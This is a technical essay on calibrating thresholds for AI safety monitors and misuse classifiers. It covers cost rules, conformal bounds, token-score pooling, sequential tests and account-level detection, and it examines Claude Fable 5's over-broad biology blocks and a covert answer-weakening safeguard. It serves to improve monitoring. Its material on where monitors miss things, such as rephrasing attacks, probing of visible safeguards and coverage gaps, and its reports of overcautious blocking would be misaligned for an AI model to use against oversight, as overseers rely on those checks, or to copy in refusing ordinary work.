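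### Setting the threshold by cost

Let C_FP be the cost of flagging a harmless exchange and C_FN the cost of missing a harmful one. If an exchange has probability *p* of being harmful, flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_FP, and letting it pass has an expected cost of *p* × C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

*p* × C_FN > (1 − *p*) × C_FP, or equivalently *p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/1,000, or 0.1%. Nearly all the exchanges just above that threshold will be harmless, but at that ratio, preventing one miss justifies up to 999 false alarms.

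The rule requires probabilities calibrated to the service's own traffic. If developers calibrated a monitor on a test set that was half harmful, a probability of 0.1% at the example service corresponds to a raw score of about 0.91. An operator who instead set the threshold at a raw score of 0.001 would flag exchanges with as little as a 1 in 10 million chance of being harmful.

Probabilities this small are hard to verify, and the harm each kind of error would do is usually even less certain. Helping someone make a pathogen is far worse than producing an insult, so a service that screens for both needs a separate threshold for each. The harm from a false alarm depends on how the service responds to the flag. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a conversation that switches to a weaker model stays there until the user switches back.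 One false alarm can therefore affect many answers.

### Setting the threshold from a sample

An operator who can't quantify the harm from each kind of error can choose an acceptable false positive rate and set the threshold to match it on a sample of ordinary traffic. Cunningham and colleagues did roughly this when they set classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat. This method works with uncalibrated scores because it uses only their ranking, but it assumes that the sample resembles live traffic.

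A fixed false positive rate still implies a trade-off between false alarms and misses. In the earlier example, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, Monitor C catches 20 of the day's 100 harmful exchanges and Monitor D catches 70. Raising the rate to 1% would add about 9,000 false alarms for each monitor. Monitor C would catch 40 more harmful exchanges, with 225 extra false alarms for each one, while D would catch only five more, with 1,800 for each. If a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the higher rate is worthwhile for C but not for D.

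Google DeepMind's approach makes the trade-off explicit. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of false positive and miss rates on validation data, with the most weight on false alarms from ordinary prompts. The weights have to reflect the base rate as well as the costs. At the example service, with a miss costing 999 times as much as a false alarm, the average cost per exchange is

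0.9999 × false positive rate + 0.0999 × miss rate.

The false positive rate should get about ten times the weight of the miss rate because harmless exchanges are so much more common than harmful ones, even though each miss does far more harm than a false positive.

The Youden index is recall minus the false positive rate, so it gives the two rates equal weight. The threshold with the highest index would be a poor choice for the example service, although choosing it is common practice. Both C and D reach their highest index at a false positive rate of 5%, which means about 50,000 false alarms a day. With one harmful exchange in 10,000, weighting the rates equally treats a miss as 9,999 times as bad as a false alarm.

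Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, tested three toxicity classifiers at the Youden threshold and at a stricter one, the lowest score of any harmful item in the evaluation set. The stricter threshold catches every harmful item in that set by construction, but it could miss a new harmful item that scores lower than all of them. It also depends on a single item, so one harmless text mislabeled as harmful could push the threshold low enough to flag most of the traffic.

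To look beyond the known items, Kezins and colleagues drew boxes around the activations that harmful texts produced in each classifier's last layer. They then calculated the lowest score anywhere in each box. With two activations, weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −1, the method works like this:

1. One harmful item has activations of 1 and −2, which give a logit of 3 and a score of 0.95. Another has activations of 3 and 1, which give a logit of 4 and a score of 0.98.
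2. The smallest box around both items also contains the point (1, 1).
3. That point has a logit of 0 and a score of 0.50, so a threshold of 0.90 would miss it.

Kezins and colleagues found such gaps in all three classifiers at both thresholds. However, the method can't turn a point in the box back into text, and perhaps no real prompt produces those activations. The gaps show that the classifiers lack a proof of full coverage, not that a harmful prompt would get through.

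A second test described the harmful activations as a probability distribution instead of a box. The estimated share of this distribution above the Youden threshold was 90% for the classifier based on GPT-2, 80% for Llama-3.1-8B and 55% for BERT. The stricter threshold raised BERT's share to 100%. The study's data contained 10,000 harmful texts but only 100 harmless ones, far too few to measure the false alarms that a stricter threshold would add.

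### Guarantees from a finite sample

An operator can estimate the chance that the next harmful item will score below the lowest known score by assuming that it comes from the same source as the *n* known harmful items, so that each of the *n* + 1 items is equally likely to have the lowest score. The chance is then 1/(*n* + 1).

Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods, generalises this argument. If the operator flags everything from the *k*-th lowest of *n* harmful scores upwards, the chance of missing the next harmful item is at most *k*/(*n* + 1). With 199 harmful items and a threshold at the tenth lowest score, this limit is 5%. The same argument limits false alarms. If the operator flags only scores above the highest of 999 harmless items, the next harmless item has at most a 0.1% chance of being flagged.

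These guarantees are averages over all the samples the operator might have drawn. For any one sample of 999 harmless items, there is still about a 37% chance that the true false positive rate is above 0.1%. By the 3/*n* rule, the operator needs about 3,000 items to be 95% sure that the rate is no higher than 0.1%.

The guarantee no longer holds when new items come from a different source than the sample, as when Tehabsim and colleagues moved from curated instructions to real users' prompts. Attackers break the assumption deliberately when they rephrase a request until it passes, which selects for low scores. The assumption also fails if the sample contains many versions of one request, or if developers used the same items to train the monitor.

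Even when the guarantee holds, it covers only average recall, so recall in one category can still be poor. It also does not limit false alarms, which may be intolerably frequent at the threshold needed to meet it.

### Several thresholds for one score

A service can use one score to choose among several responses, because some do less damage when the monitor is wrong. Logging a harmless exchange for review takes a little staff time and somewhat reduces the user's privacy. Rerouting it to a weaker model may produce a worse answer, and blocking it leaves the user without an answer.

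The cost rule extends to this case. A stronger response is worthwhile when

*p* > extra cost if harmless / (extra cost if harmless + extra harm prevented if harmful).

The table applies this rule to invented costs. Logging prevents some harm because reviewers can suspend accounts. Blocking prevents more harm than rerouting to a weaker model, which might still help with the harmful request.

| Response | Cost if harmless | Harm prevented if harmful | Use when probability of harm exceeds |
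|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Log for review | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Reroute | 21 | 5,000 | 0.5% |
| Block | 121 | 7,000 | 4.8% |

With these costs, a flag from monitor A, which is right 0.18% of the time, justifies only logging, while a flag from monitor B, which is right about 8% of the time, justifies a block. A service that passes flagged exchanges to a more expensive monitor can set the threshold for passing them on even lower, since the user sees no effect unless the second monitor also flags the exchange.

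### When reviewers can read 500 flags a day

Review by people has a fixed capacity. Suppose the example service's reviewers can read 500 exchanges a day, while monitor B flags 1,090, of which 90 are harmful. If reviewers read them in the order they arrive, they will find about 41 harmful ones. If monitor B also gives scores, they can start with the highest:

| Exchanges, ranked by score | Harmful | Harmless | Share harmful | Response |
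|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Top 100 | 60 | 40 | 60% | Block and review |
| Next 400 | 18 | 382 | 4.5% | Reroute and review |
| Next 590 | 12 | 578 | 2.0% | Reroute |
| Next 3,000 | 5 | 2,995 | 0.17% | Log |
| All others | 5 | 995,905 | 0.0005% | None |

Reviewers who read the top 500 exchanges find 78 harmful ones, nearly twice as many. The service can still reroute the next 590 automatically, because the limit applies only to work that people do.

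If reviewers skipped the top 100 exchanges, which the service has already blocked, and read further down the list, only two more harmful exchanges would be blocked or reviewed, and nobody would notice the 40 wrongful blocks. Setting aside 50 reviews for a sample of unflagged exchanges would mean about two fewer detections a day, a modest loss in return for some evidence about missed harm.

A threshold based on capacity also has to change when traffic does. If traffic doubled but the mix stayed the same, 500 reviews would cover about 67% of the harmful exchanges instead of 78%. A lower flag rate reduces the reviewers' workload. Cunningham and colleagues measured a rate of 0.05% for their final system, which would give this service 500 flags a day. They say that an earlier Anthropic system's practical use was limited by its refusal rate of 0.38% of production traffic, which would mean 3,800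 a day here.

### Claude Fable 5's safety margin

Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably benign, so that only requests that look clearly safe get through. It calls this buffer the safety margin. The margin makes the classifiers less likely to miss a harmful request, and a jailbreak that only slightly lowers a request's score may unlock only a harmless task. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Claude Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

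The margin was widest in biology. When Fable 5 launched on 9 June 2026, Anthropic said most requests about biology and chemistry would go to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Its developer guide, *Classifier Fallback & Billing*, said the fallback covered every topic related to biology. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) confirmed that the company had intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked.

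The company gave several reasons for using a broad classifier. Its tests showed that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some complex biological tasks and could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. It also argued that harmful and beneficial work can look alike. For example, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. A narrower classifier would have taken more research, which Anthropic estimated would have delayed the model by weeks or months.

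Anthropic considered a miss potentially catastrophic, and rerouting to Opus made each false alarm less harmful than a refusal would have been. Both are reasons to set a lower threshold. However, biologists got little of what made the model better than Opus, while users in other fields got it sooner.

Users soon complained. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, a news report, describes a session that was flagged when the user had typed only "hello", with no files or tool calls. Another user couldn't get help editing a résumé for a security job. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, complained that the word "cancer" triggered a flag. Flagging "hello" is a mistake under any policy, but Anthropic may have intended to flag "cancer" at the time. Complaints like these show that errors occurred, but they can't be used to estimate the error rate.

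*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, calling the release exciting but the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Joseph Perla, who runs a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

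### Moving the threshold or improving the classifier

False alarms can fall because of a higher threshold, a better classifier or a more permissive policy. Raising the threshold predictably reduces the number of harmful exchanges a monitor catches. At a false positive rate of 20%, monitor C produces about 200,000 false alarms a day and catches 99 of the 100 harmful exchanges. Raising its threshold enough to cut false alarms by 85% would reduce its catches to about 75. A better classifier could cut false alarms by the same amount and still catch 99.

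On 7 August, Anthropic announced an update that reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests. The company rewrote the classifier's constitution, the rules that define which content is blocked or allowed, to describe harmless uses in more detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, then retrained the classifier on new data produced from the revised rules. Fable 5 could then answer everyday health questions, such as how to interpret lab results, and give doctors more help with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to an Opus model, by then Opus 5.

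Anthropic says the update both improved the classifier and moved its boundary closer to the dangerous requests. It also says it verified that the new classifier still generally flags harmful content and dual-use research. An outsider would need the recall of the old and new classifiers on the same harmful items to separate the effects of the two changes.

The September cybersecurity changes included a policy change. *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's announcement of the next version, attributes part of a 60% reduction to a decision to let the model look for software vulnerabilities, work that the earlier categories had partly classed as high-risk. Reclassifying requests as acceptable reduces flags even if the classifier is no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. According to the new version's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic also chose a wider safety margin because the model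 was more capable at cyberattacks. The classifiers still produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, though they triggered more often than those on Opus 5.

### What the reported rates measure

Anthropic's published rates for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 have different denominators:

| Reported figure | What was counted | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5%, June | Sessions with at least one fallback | All sessions |
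| About 85% fewer, August | Biology-related fallbacks in Anthropic's tests | The classifier before the update |
| 85% fewer, September | Flags on benign elementary biology and medical requests | The classifier at launch |
| About 60% fewer, September | Cyber interventions per Claude Code session | The previous safeguards on Fable 5 |

A rate per session can't be compared with one per request. If every session had 20 requests and each request had the same independent chance of a flag, a rate of 5% per session would mean about 0.26% per request. Real flags probably cluster in certain conversations, so they wouldn't be independent. The average also hides differences between users. If 4% of sessions were about biology and all of them fell back, the overall rate could still be under 5%.

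The two 85% figures may not describe the same improvement. Suppose the launch classifier caused 1,000 biology fallbacks a day, 900 from elementary questions and 100 from professional research. If only the elementary fallbacks fell, by 85%, 235 fallbacks would remain, a total reduction of 76.5%. Both figures can be right only if professional requests made up a very small share of the fallbacks, or if they fell back less often too. Axios shortened the September claim to 85% fewer interventions on "medical or biology questions", which leaves out the restriction to benign, elementary ones.

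The September announcement also describes the 60% in two ways, as a cut in false positives and as a cut in all cyber interventions per session for users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. A cyber classifier that Anthropic introduced at the end of June flagged more benign coding requests than the one before it, so part of the later cut may have only reversed that increase.

These documents use "false positive" in two ways. The system card defines false positives as uses that the classifier is not intended to block, which excludes deliberate blocks in the safety margin. The August post counts very low-risk requests in the margin as false positives. Under the system card's definition, a company could reduce its false positive rate by declaring a wider margin while still blocking all the same requests.

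### Whether users should see that a safeguard fired

Fable 5's biology and cybersecurity fallbacks come with a notice, and users can choose to have the conversation pause instead of switching models. At launch, one safeguard gave no notice when it limited help with developing frontier AI models, such as building the infrastructure to train them. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the original system card, which said Anthropic would limit the model's effectiveness through methods such as modifying the prompt or steering its internal activations. Users would still get an answer from Fable 5, but it would be deliberately weakened.

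Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If all the affected traffic came from 0.1% of organisations, and they sent only 0.1% of total traffic, the safeguard would weaken the responses to 30% of their requests. Those organisations probably send more than that, which would lower the percentage, but a tiny overall rate can still matter a great deal to the few customers it affects.

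Goldman reports in Fortune that criticism began within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, said it was appalling to lose access to a leading model in such an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called the practice "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried.

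Ball objected to the secrecy, but Howard's complaint would apply to an open refusal too. Anthropic apologised within two days and addressed the secrecy by saying that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. It later revised the system card to match. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but thought the company should drop this category of refusals entirely.

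Willison also quotes Anthropic's reason for hiding the safeguard. Users can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so making one robust enough takes time. The company said a hidden one could target requests more narrowly, which allowed it to launch quickly with very few false positives. The argument about probing is sound, since attackers can learn from the notices whether each attempt worked. But outsiders couldn't have checked the claim about false positives. Users who don't know that the service has weakened their answers can't report a mistake, so a lack of complaints wouldn't have been evidence of accuracy. After the reversal, a spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers.

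A notice also has to reach whoever needs it. When Fable 5 switched models in Claude Code, the software recorded the switch in a separate log rather than in the answer, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Evaluators who wanted to measure Fable 5 alone had to search the logs for answers that Opus had written.

Anthropic now discourages probing partly by charging for some blocked requests. According to its help page, it charges for requests blocked before any output if the classifier involved covers biology, frontier AI development or attempts to copy the model's abilities. It doesn't charge for such blocks in other categories, including cybersecurity. The charges make repeated probing more expensive, but harmless users also pay for some requests that are blocked by mistake. Anthropic says that, as of September 2026, its false positive rates are lowest in the categories where it charges.

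## Scoring long responses, conversations and accounts

A monitor that scores every token of a response, or every exchange in a conversation, produces many scores that the service must turn into one decision. The simplest rule is to flag the response or conversation if any score passes the threshold, but each extra score adds another chance of a false alarm.

### Repeated looks

Suppose a monitor has a false positive rate of 0.05% per exchange, and a harmless session (one conversation) has 50 exchanges. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one flag in the session is

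1 − (1 − 0.0005)⁵⁰ ≈ 2.5%.

A customer with 20 such sessions a month has a 39% chance of at least one false flag that month.

Errors within a session are rarely independent. A nurse who asks about drug doses all afternoon may trigger the same mistake several times. The monitor still produces an average of 50 × 0.0005 = 0.025 false flags per harmless session, but they fall in fewer sessions:

share of harmless sessions flagged = 0.025 / average number of flags in a flagged session

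If flagged sessions average five flags each, the share of sessions flagged is 0.5%. If all 50 exchanges in a session get the same verdict, it is 0.05%. It cannot exceed 2.5%, however the verdicts depend on each other.

The same monitor on the same traffic has different rates per exchange, per session and per user, so one product's rate per exchange can't be meaningfully compared with another's rate per session. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) reports that at least one of two detectors for abuse aimed at a chatbot fired on 4.96% of user turns and 6.82% of conversations. The gap is small because the conversations were short, with about two user turns each, inferred from the published confidence intervals.

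Recall and the base rate also depend on the unit being scored. Suppose the example service's 1,000,000 exchanges form 20,000 sessions of 50, and the 100 harmful exchanges fall in 20 sessions, five in each. The base rate is then 1 in 10,000 for exchanges and 1 in 1,000 for sessions. A monitor that catches 60% of harmful exchanges would catch 99% of harmful sessions if its misses were independent, but only 60% if all five harmful exchanges in a session always got the same verdict.

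*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) points out that the label "jailbreak" varies in meaning between data sets, with some applying it to a conversation when the user attempts a jailbreak and others only when the model complies.

An operator can limit false alarms per session without assuming independence. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, set the threshold using complete sequences instead of single scores. In effect, they take the most suspicious score from each harmless conversation and choose a threshold that few of those scores exceed. With 1,999 harmless conversations and a limit of 0.1%, their formula allows one conversation to trigger a flag, since (1 + 1) / (1,999 + 1) = 0.1%. This is the conformal argument from the previous section, applied to whole sessions. It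 requires live sessions to resemble the sample in both length and content.

### Pooling token scores

A long response or prompt raises the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose a probe scores two texts. The first contains a harmful passage of four consecutive tokens, each with a logit of 3. The second is harmless but contains a single stray token with a logit of 5. Every other token in both texts has a logit of −2. The table shows each text's pooled score under several methods, with a threshold of 0.

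| Pooling method | Harmful passage in 20 tokens | Same passage in 2,000 tokens | Stray token in 20 tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mean | −1.00 | −1.99 | −1.65 |
| Attention-weighted mean | 1.57 | −1.90 | 0.41 |
| Maximum | 3.00 | 3.00 | 5.00 |
| Exponential moving average, highest value | 2.69 | 2.69 | 1.50 |
| Maximum of rolling means over 4 tokens | 3.00 | 3.00 | −0.25 |

The mean misses the harmful passage even in the short text. The attention-weighted mean, which here gives each high-scoring token ten times the weight of the others, detects the passage among 20 tokens but not among 2,000. The maximum detects it at any length, but gives the stray token a higher score than the harmful passage.

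An exponential moving average updates a running value at every token:

new average = α × current logit + (1 − α) × previous average

With α at 0.5, the average rises from −2 to 0.5 on the first harmful token and reaches 2.69 on the fourth. Half the weight is on the current token, so one stray token is enough to raise an alarm. A smaller α would make the average less sensitive to stray tokens but slower to respond to short passages.

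Only the rolling mean classifies all three texts correctly, partly because its window is exactly as long as the harmful passage. With a 16-token window, the passage would score −0.75 and go undetected, so choosing the length requires a guess about how long harmful passages will be.

The result also depends on whether the method averages logits or probabilities. A stray logit of 50 would lift the moving average of the logits to 24. If the probe converts each logit to a probability first, the same token can lift the average to at most 0.56, whereas the four-token passage lifts it to 0.90. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues averaged probabilities. They trained their probe as a mean probe and switched to a moving average only after training. The mean probe did worse than the smallest separate classifier they tested, which used about 0.6% as much compute as the main model. With the moving average,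 the probe's performance fell between that of classifiers using 2% and 9% as much compute as the main model.

### Google DeepMind's results on long inputs

Kramár and colleagues tested more of these designs than the comparison of long inputs earlier showed. One of them is MultiMax, which has several heads, each a different way of scoring tokens. MultiMax takes the highest token score from each head and adds them up:

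MultiMax score = Σ over heads (highest token score for that head)

If one head peaks at 3 near the start of a prompt and another peaks at 2 half a million tokens later, the total is 5. The other tokens don't lower this total, but it can combine unrelated peaks from distant parts of the text.

| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long ordinary prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless conversations flagged |
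|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear, exponential moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 75.4% |
| Attention in training, MultiMax in use | 0.0% | 44.0% | 2.7% | 70.5% |
| MultiMax in training and use | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% | 3.3% |
| Moving window in training, MultiMax in use | 1.7% | 1.9% | 22.0% | 11.5% |
| Design found by AlphaEvolve | 4.8% | 1.7% | 32.1% | 6.6% |

The second row shows how much the pooling matters. With its normal attention weights, this probe hardly fired on long prompts, harmful or harmless. With MultiMax, it missed none of the attacks but flagged 44% of the ordinary prompts. Kramár and colleagues' own results contradict their claim that attention weighting makes a probe fire too often on long inputs.

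Training with MultiMax brought the false alarms down to 7.8%. However, a version with 20 heads flagged 82.1% of long harmless prompts in the earlier comparison. Each head's highest score tends to rise with prompt length, and adding 20 of these scores together could magnify the effect, especially because the team set thresholds on short prompts.

The moving-window probe from the earlier comparison takes an attention-weighted mean within every stretch of ten tokens. It did about as well on long inputs when pooled with MultiMax. The last design in the table, which also did well, came from AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to rewrite and improve programs. AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs and independently arrived at something like MultiMax. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points and found no significant difference among the best ones,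 so the small gaps between the last two rows may be due to chance.

### Judging a response before it ends

Pooling scores over a finished text is easier than judging a response while the main model is still writing it. A monitor that can stop a response must decide at every token whether to do so, but developers usually label the whole exchange rather than each token.

Suppose two training examples begin with the same harmless paragraph, and only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. Ordinary training applies each example's label to all its tokens, so the shared paragraph is labelled harmful in one example and harmless in the other. The probe minimises its loss by giving the paragraph a 0.5 probability of being harmful. This matches how often the paragraph leads to dangerous instructions in the training data, but the paragraph itself is harmless, and 0.5 would be far too high a forecast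 for real traffic.

Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to the training in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The first replaces each token's logit with the average over the last 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

A single odd token can no longer cause a whole response to be flagged, because if the other 15 logits in the window were −2, it would need a logit above 30 to bring the average above 0. In deployment, the team uses an exponential moving average instead, because it requires storing only one number between tokens rather than the last 16.

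The second change gives the most suspicious positions the most weight in the loss. The weight of position *t* is

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ).

Suppose three positions in a response have smoothed logits of −3, −1 and 2. Their weights are 0.6%, 4.7% and 94.6%. The table compares the resulting loss with an ordinary average over the three positions.

| True label of the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with the new weights |
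|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful | 1.50 | 0.20 |
| Harmless | 0.83 | 2.03 |

The probe receives almost no penalty for scoring the early positions of a harmful exchange as harmless, but the penalty for its one confident mistake on a harmless exchange more than doubles. These penalties suit a monitor that blocks everything after its first flag.

Cunningham and colleagues trained probes with both changes, with either one and with neither, then tested them on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, with thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. Each change alone reduced the number of attacks that got through, and the two together worked best. The full probe, which reads all of the model's layers, let through about 1.4%. An attack counted as stopped if the probe flagged it at any point in the response, so some harmful text may already have reached the user. The researchers acknowledge that this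 could make the success rate of attacks look too low. None of the attacks had been designed to evade these probes.

Labeling individual tokens avoids the problem but has drawbacks. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) introduces FineHarm, a data set of about 29,000 prompt-response pairs with token-level labels, and a monitor trained on it.

Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) take another approach in *Predict, Don't React*, training a monitor called StreamGuard to forecast how harmful the rest of a response will be. For a given opening, four language models write four continuations each, and a guard model scores all 16. If it scored 12 of them 1 and the other four 0, the training target would be 0.75. When an opening nearly always leads to harm, the monitor can then react before any harmful detail appears, though it will sometimes stop a response that would have turned out harmless.

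Kavumba and colleagues compared StreamGuard with Qwen3Guard-Stream, which looks for the point where a response has already become unsafe. Both count a response as unsafe only after two unsafe verdicts in a row. Neighbouring verdicts are based on nearly the same text, so this rule removes fewer false alarms than two independent checks would. A flag counted as in time if it came by the end of the sentence where the harm begins, so a user could still have read most of that sentence. On 813 unsafe responses, the larger StreamGuard flagged 92.6% in time, flagged 2.5% late and missed 4.9%. The strict version of Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged 89.9% in time and missed 7.9%. On harmless responses chosen to look unsafe, the false positive rates were almost the same, at 4.5% and 4.6%.

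### Evidence spread over several turns

Some conversations become harmful gradually, with no single turn suspicious enough to flag. If the scores are independent, an operator can combine them by adding the logarithms of their likelihood ratios to the logarithm of the prior odds:

log odds after *n* turns = log prior odds + log LR₁ + log LR₂ + … + log LRₙ

At the example service, one session in 1,000 is harmful, so the prior odds are 1 to 999. One turn with a likelihood ratio of 5 raises the probability to 0.5%. Five such turns multiply the odds by 5⁵ = 3,125 and raise the probability to 76%. A turn that looks harmless has a ratio below 1, so it lowers the odds.

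The calculation fails if the five turns repeat one piece of evidence. A chemistry student who asks five versions of the same question may get the same mistaken score each time. The combined ratio is then 5 rather than 3,125, and the probability is still 0.5%. Monitors that reread the whole conversation at every turn make this worse, because a suspicious opening raises all the later scores. The correct ratio for each turn is the probability of its score in harmful sessions divided by the probability in harmless sessions, both given the earlier scores. Estimating this ratio takes many labeled conversations. At a minimum, an operator should check the summed score's calibration on complete sessions that were not used to fit it.

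*THRD* (2026) describes a system that rates each turn's risk from 1 to 5 and combines the ratings over the conversation. To convert these ratings into likelihood ratios, the operator would have to measure how often each one occurs in harmful and harmless conversations.

### Sequential tests

When a monitor adds up evidence across a session and checks the total after every turn, a harmless session can cross the threshold by chance at any of those checks. A sequential test limits the probability that this ever happens, however long the session lasts.

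The usual construction starts with a value of 1 and multiplies it by a factor at each turn. *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes* (2026) sets it out for watermark detection. In a harmless session, each factor must average no more than 1, given everything that came before. By Ville's inequality, the value then has at most a probability α of ever reaching 1/α. Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, use the same result to monitor control systems and explain it as a bet. A gambler who starts with one coin and plays only fair or losing games has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever holding 1,000 coins.

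Suppose a monitor flags 1% of turns in harmless sessions and 20% in harmful ones.

1. A flagged turn multiplies the value by 0.20 / 0.01 = 20.
2. An unflagged turn multiplies it by 0.80 / 0.99 = 0.81.
3. In a harmless session, the average factor is 0.01 × 20 + 0.99 × 0.81 = 1, as the test requires.
4. To keep the total false-alarm probability at 0.1%, the service acts when the value reaches 1,000.

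Two flags in a row give a score of 400, which isn't enough to trigger the rule. Three flags are enough if no more than nine unflagged turns come before the third. Acting on any single flag would affect 39% of harmless sessions with 50 turns, whereas this rule affects at most 0.1% of harmless sessions of any length. However, the rule is slow to act. One blatantly harmful turn can't trigger it, so a service would still need an ordinary threshold for single exchanges.

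Dependence between turns can also break this guarantee. If a harmless turn has a 30% chance of being flagged after an earlier flag, the average factor at that turn is about 6.6 instead of 1. The factors therefore have to account for the session's history.

*E-valuator* (Schirmer et al., 2025) presents a test that does this for the scores of AI agents' work. It trains a separate model for each step to estimate the likelihood ratio of all the scores so far. The limit on false alarms is exact only if those estimates are exact. In the paper's mathematics experiment, the false alarm rate exceeded the limits of 5% and 10% for one of the two language models. A second version replaces the theoretical threshold with one based on the highest values that the test reached in held-out successful runs.

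Schirmer and colleagues compared both versions of E-valuator with their own simpler method, a single threshold set on complete sequences. On multi-turn conversations from Anthropic's red-teaming, scored by Llama Guard, the second version caught the largest share of harmful conversations, but the simple threshold caught them earlier. Recall was below 80% for every method. On FineHarm, with a monitor trained on that data set, recall was close to 100%, so the quality of the scores made more difference than the statistics applied to them.

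### Results for whole conversations

Benchmarks of whole conversations can be much easier than they look. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) found that the gradual attacks in the CoSafe data set all have three user turns, while the direct attacks they are contrasted with all have one. A monitor that only counted turns would therefore separate the two perfectly, with an ROC area of 1.

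They built a benchmark of eight-turn sessions in which harmful and harmless conversations cover matching topics. On a rewritten version, Llama Guard 3, Qwen3Guard and a prompted GPT-4o-mini all had ROC areas of about 1, which suggests that the synthetic conversations were still too easy. A second test used 750 human-written attacks and 222 harmless conversations, all with three user turns:

| Monitor | ROC area on human-written conversations |
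|---|---:|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.695 |
| CRA-Net, the team's own session monitor | 0.919 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 0.997 |

CRA-Net tracks how the topic, the information disclosed and how readily the model complies change over a conversation. An existing guard that just read the transcript did better. Mishra and colleagues argue that CRA-Net is still useful because it doesn't need the full transcript for each verdict. The attacks and the harmless conversations came from different collections, so differences in style may have helped all three monitors tell them apart. There were also only 222 harmless conversations, which is too few to show a false positive rate below about 1.4%, even if a monitor raises no false alarms.

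### Results for whole accounts

Isak and Dressman (2026) note in *Magnet* that most detection research stops at the end of a single conversation. They tested a monitor that tracks an account across conversations. Experts list the capabilities that a particular kind of misuse requires. A language model then checks the responses in each session and records a 1 for each capability they supplied and a 0 for each they didn't. The account's record combines these results, so a session scored 1000 and a later one scored 0010 give 1010. The monitor flags the account when its record covers a chosen fraction of the list.

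Repeats add nothing to this record, so it avoids the double counting that makes a sum of log likelihood ratios overconfident. Isak and Dressman compared it with a monitor that judges each session separately and one that judges the 20 most suspicious messages from all of an account's sessions. Their percentages fit a test set of 168 harmful and 168 harmless scenarios:

| Monitor | Harmful scenarios flagged | Harmless scenarios flagged |
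|---|---:|---:|
| Each session separately | 75 (44.6%) | 3 (1.8%) |
| 20 most suspicious messages | 121 (72.0%) | 7 (4.2%) |
| Magnet | 126 (75.0%) | 6 (3.6%) |

Looking across sessions caught far more misuse. Most of the gain came from combining the sessions at all, since Magnet's method caught only five more scenarios than the simpler alternative. The study covers two kinds of harm, and its harmless scenarios include failed attempts at misuse, which an operator might want flagged.

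A false positive rate of 3.6% per account would still be very high in deployment, producing about 36,000 false alarms for every million harmless accounts. If one account in 10,000 were harmful, only about 0.2% of Magnet's flags would be correct. The result also assumes that each person uses one account. An earlier study, *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), tested a monitor that looks for clusters of harmful requests across a user's separate conversations, and found that it still often missed misuse spread over many conversations.

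Repeated checks also make false positives more likely at the account level, because Magnet never removes a capability from an account's record. Suppose a kind of misuse requires three capabilities, and each harmless session has an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly adding each one to the record. After 1,000 sessions, a harmless account has a 63% chance of having any particular capability on its record and a 25% chance of having all three. Isak and Dressman found that adding harmless sessions to attack scenarios had little effect on performance, but this mainly tests whether harmless traffic hides an attack. Deleting entries after a few months would protect long-standing customers, but it would also erase evidence of misuse spread over a longer period.

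## Combining several monitors into one decision

A service can combine several monitors into an ensemble by running them on the same exchange and merging their scores or verdicts. Unlike in a cascade, every monitor scores every exchange, so the service pays to run all of them. The extra monitors are worth their cost only if they make different mistakes.

### Flagging when either monitor fires, or only when both do

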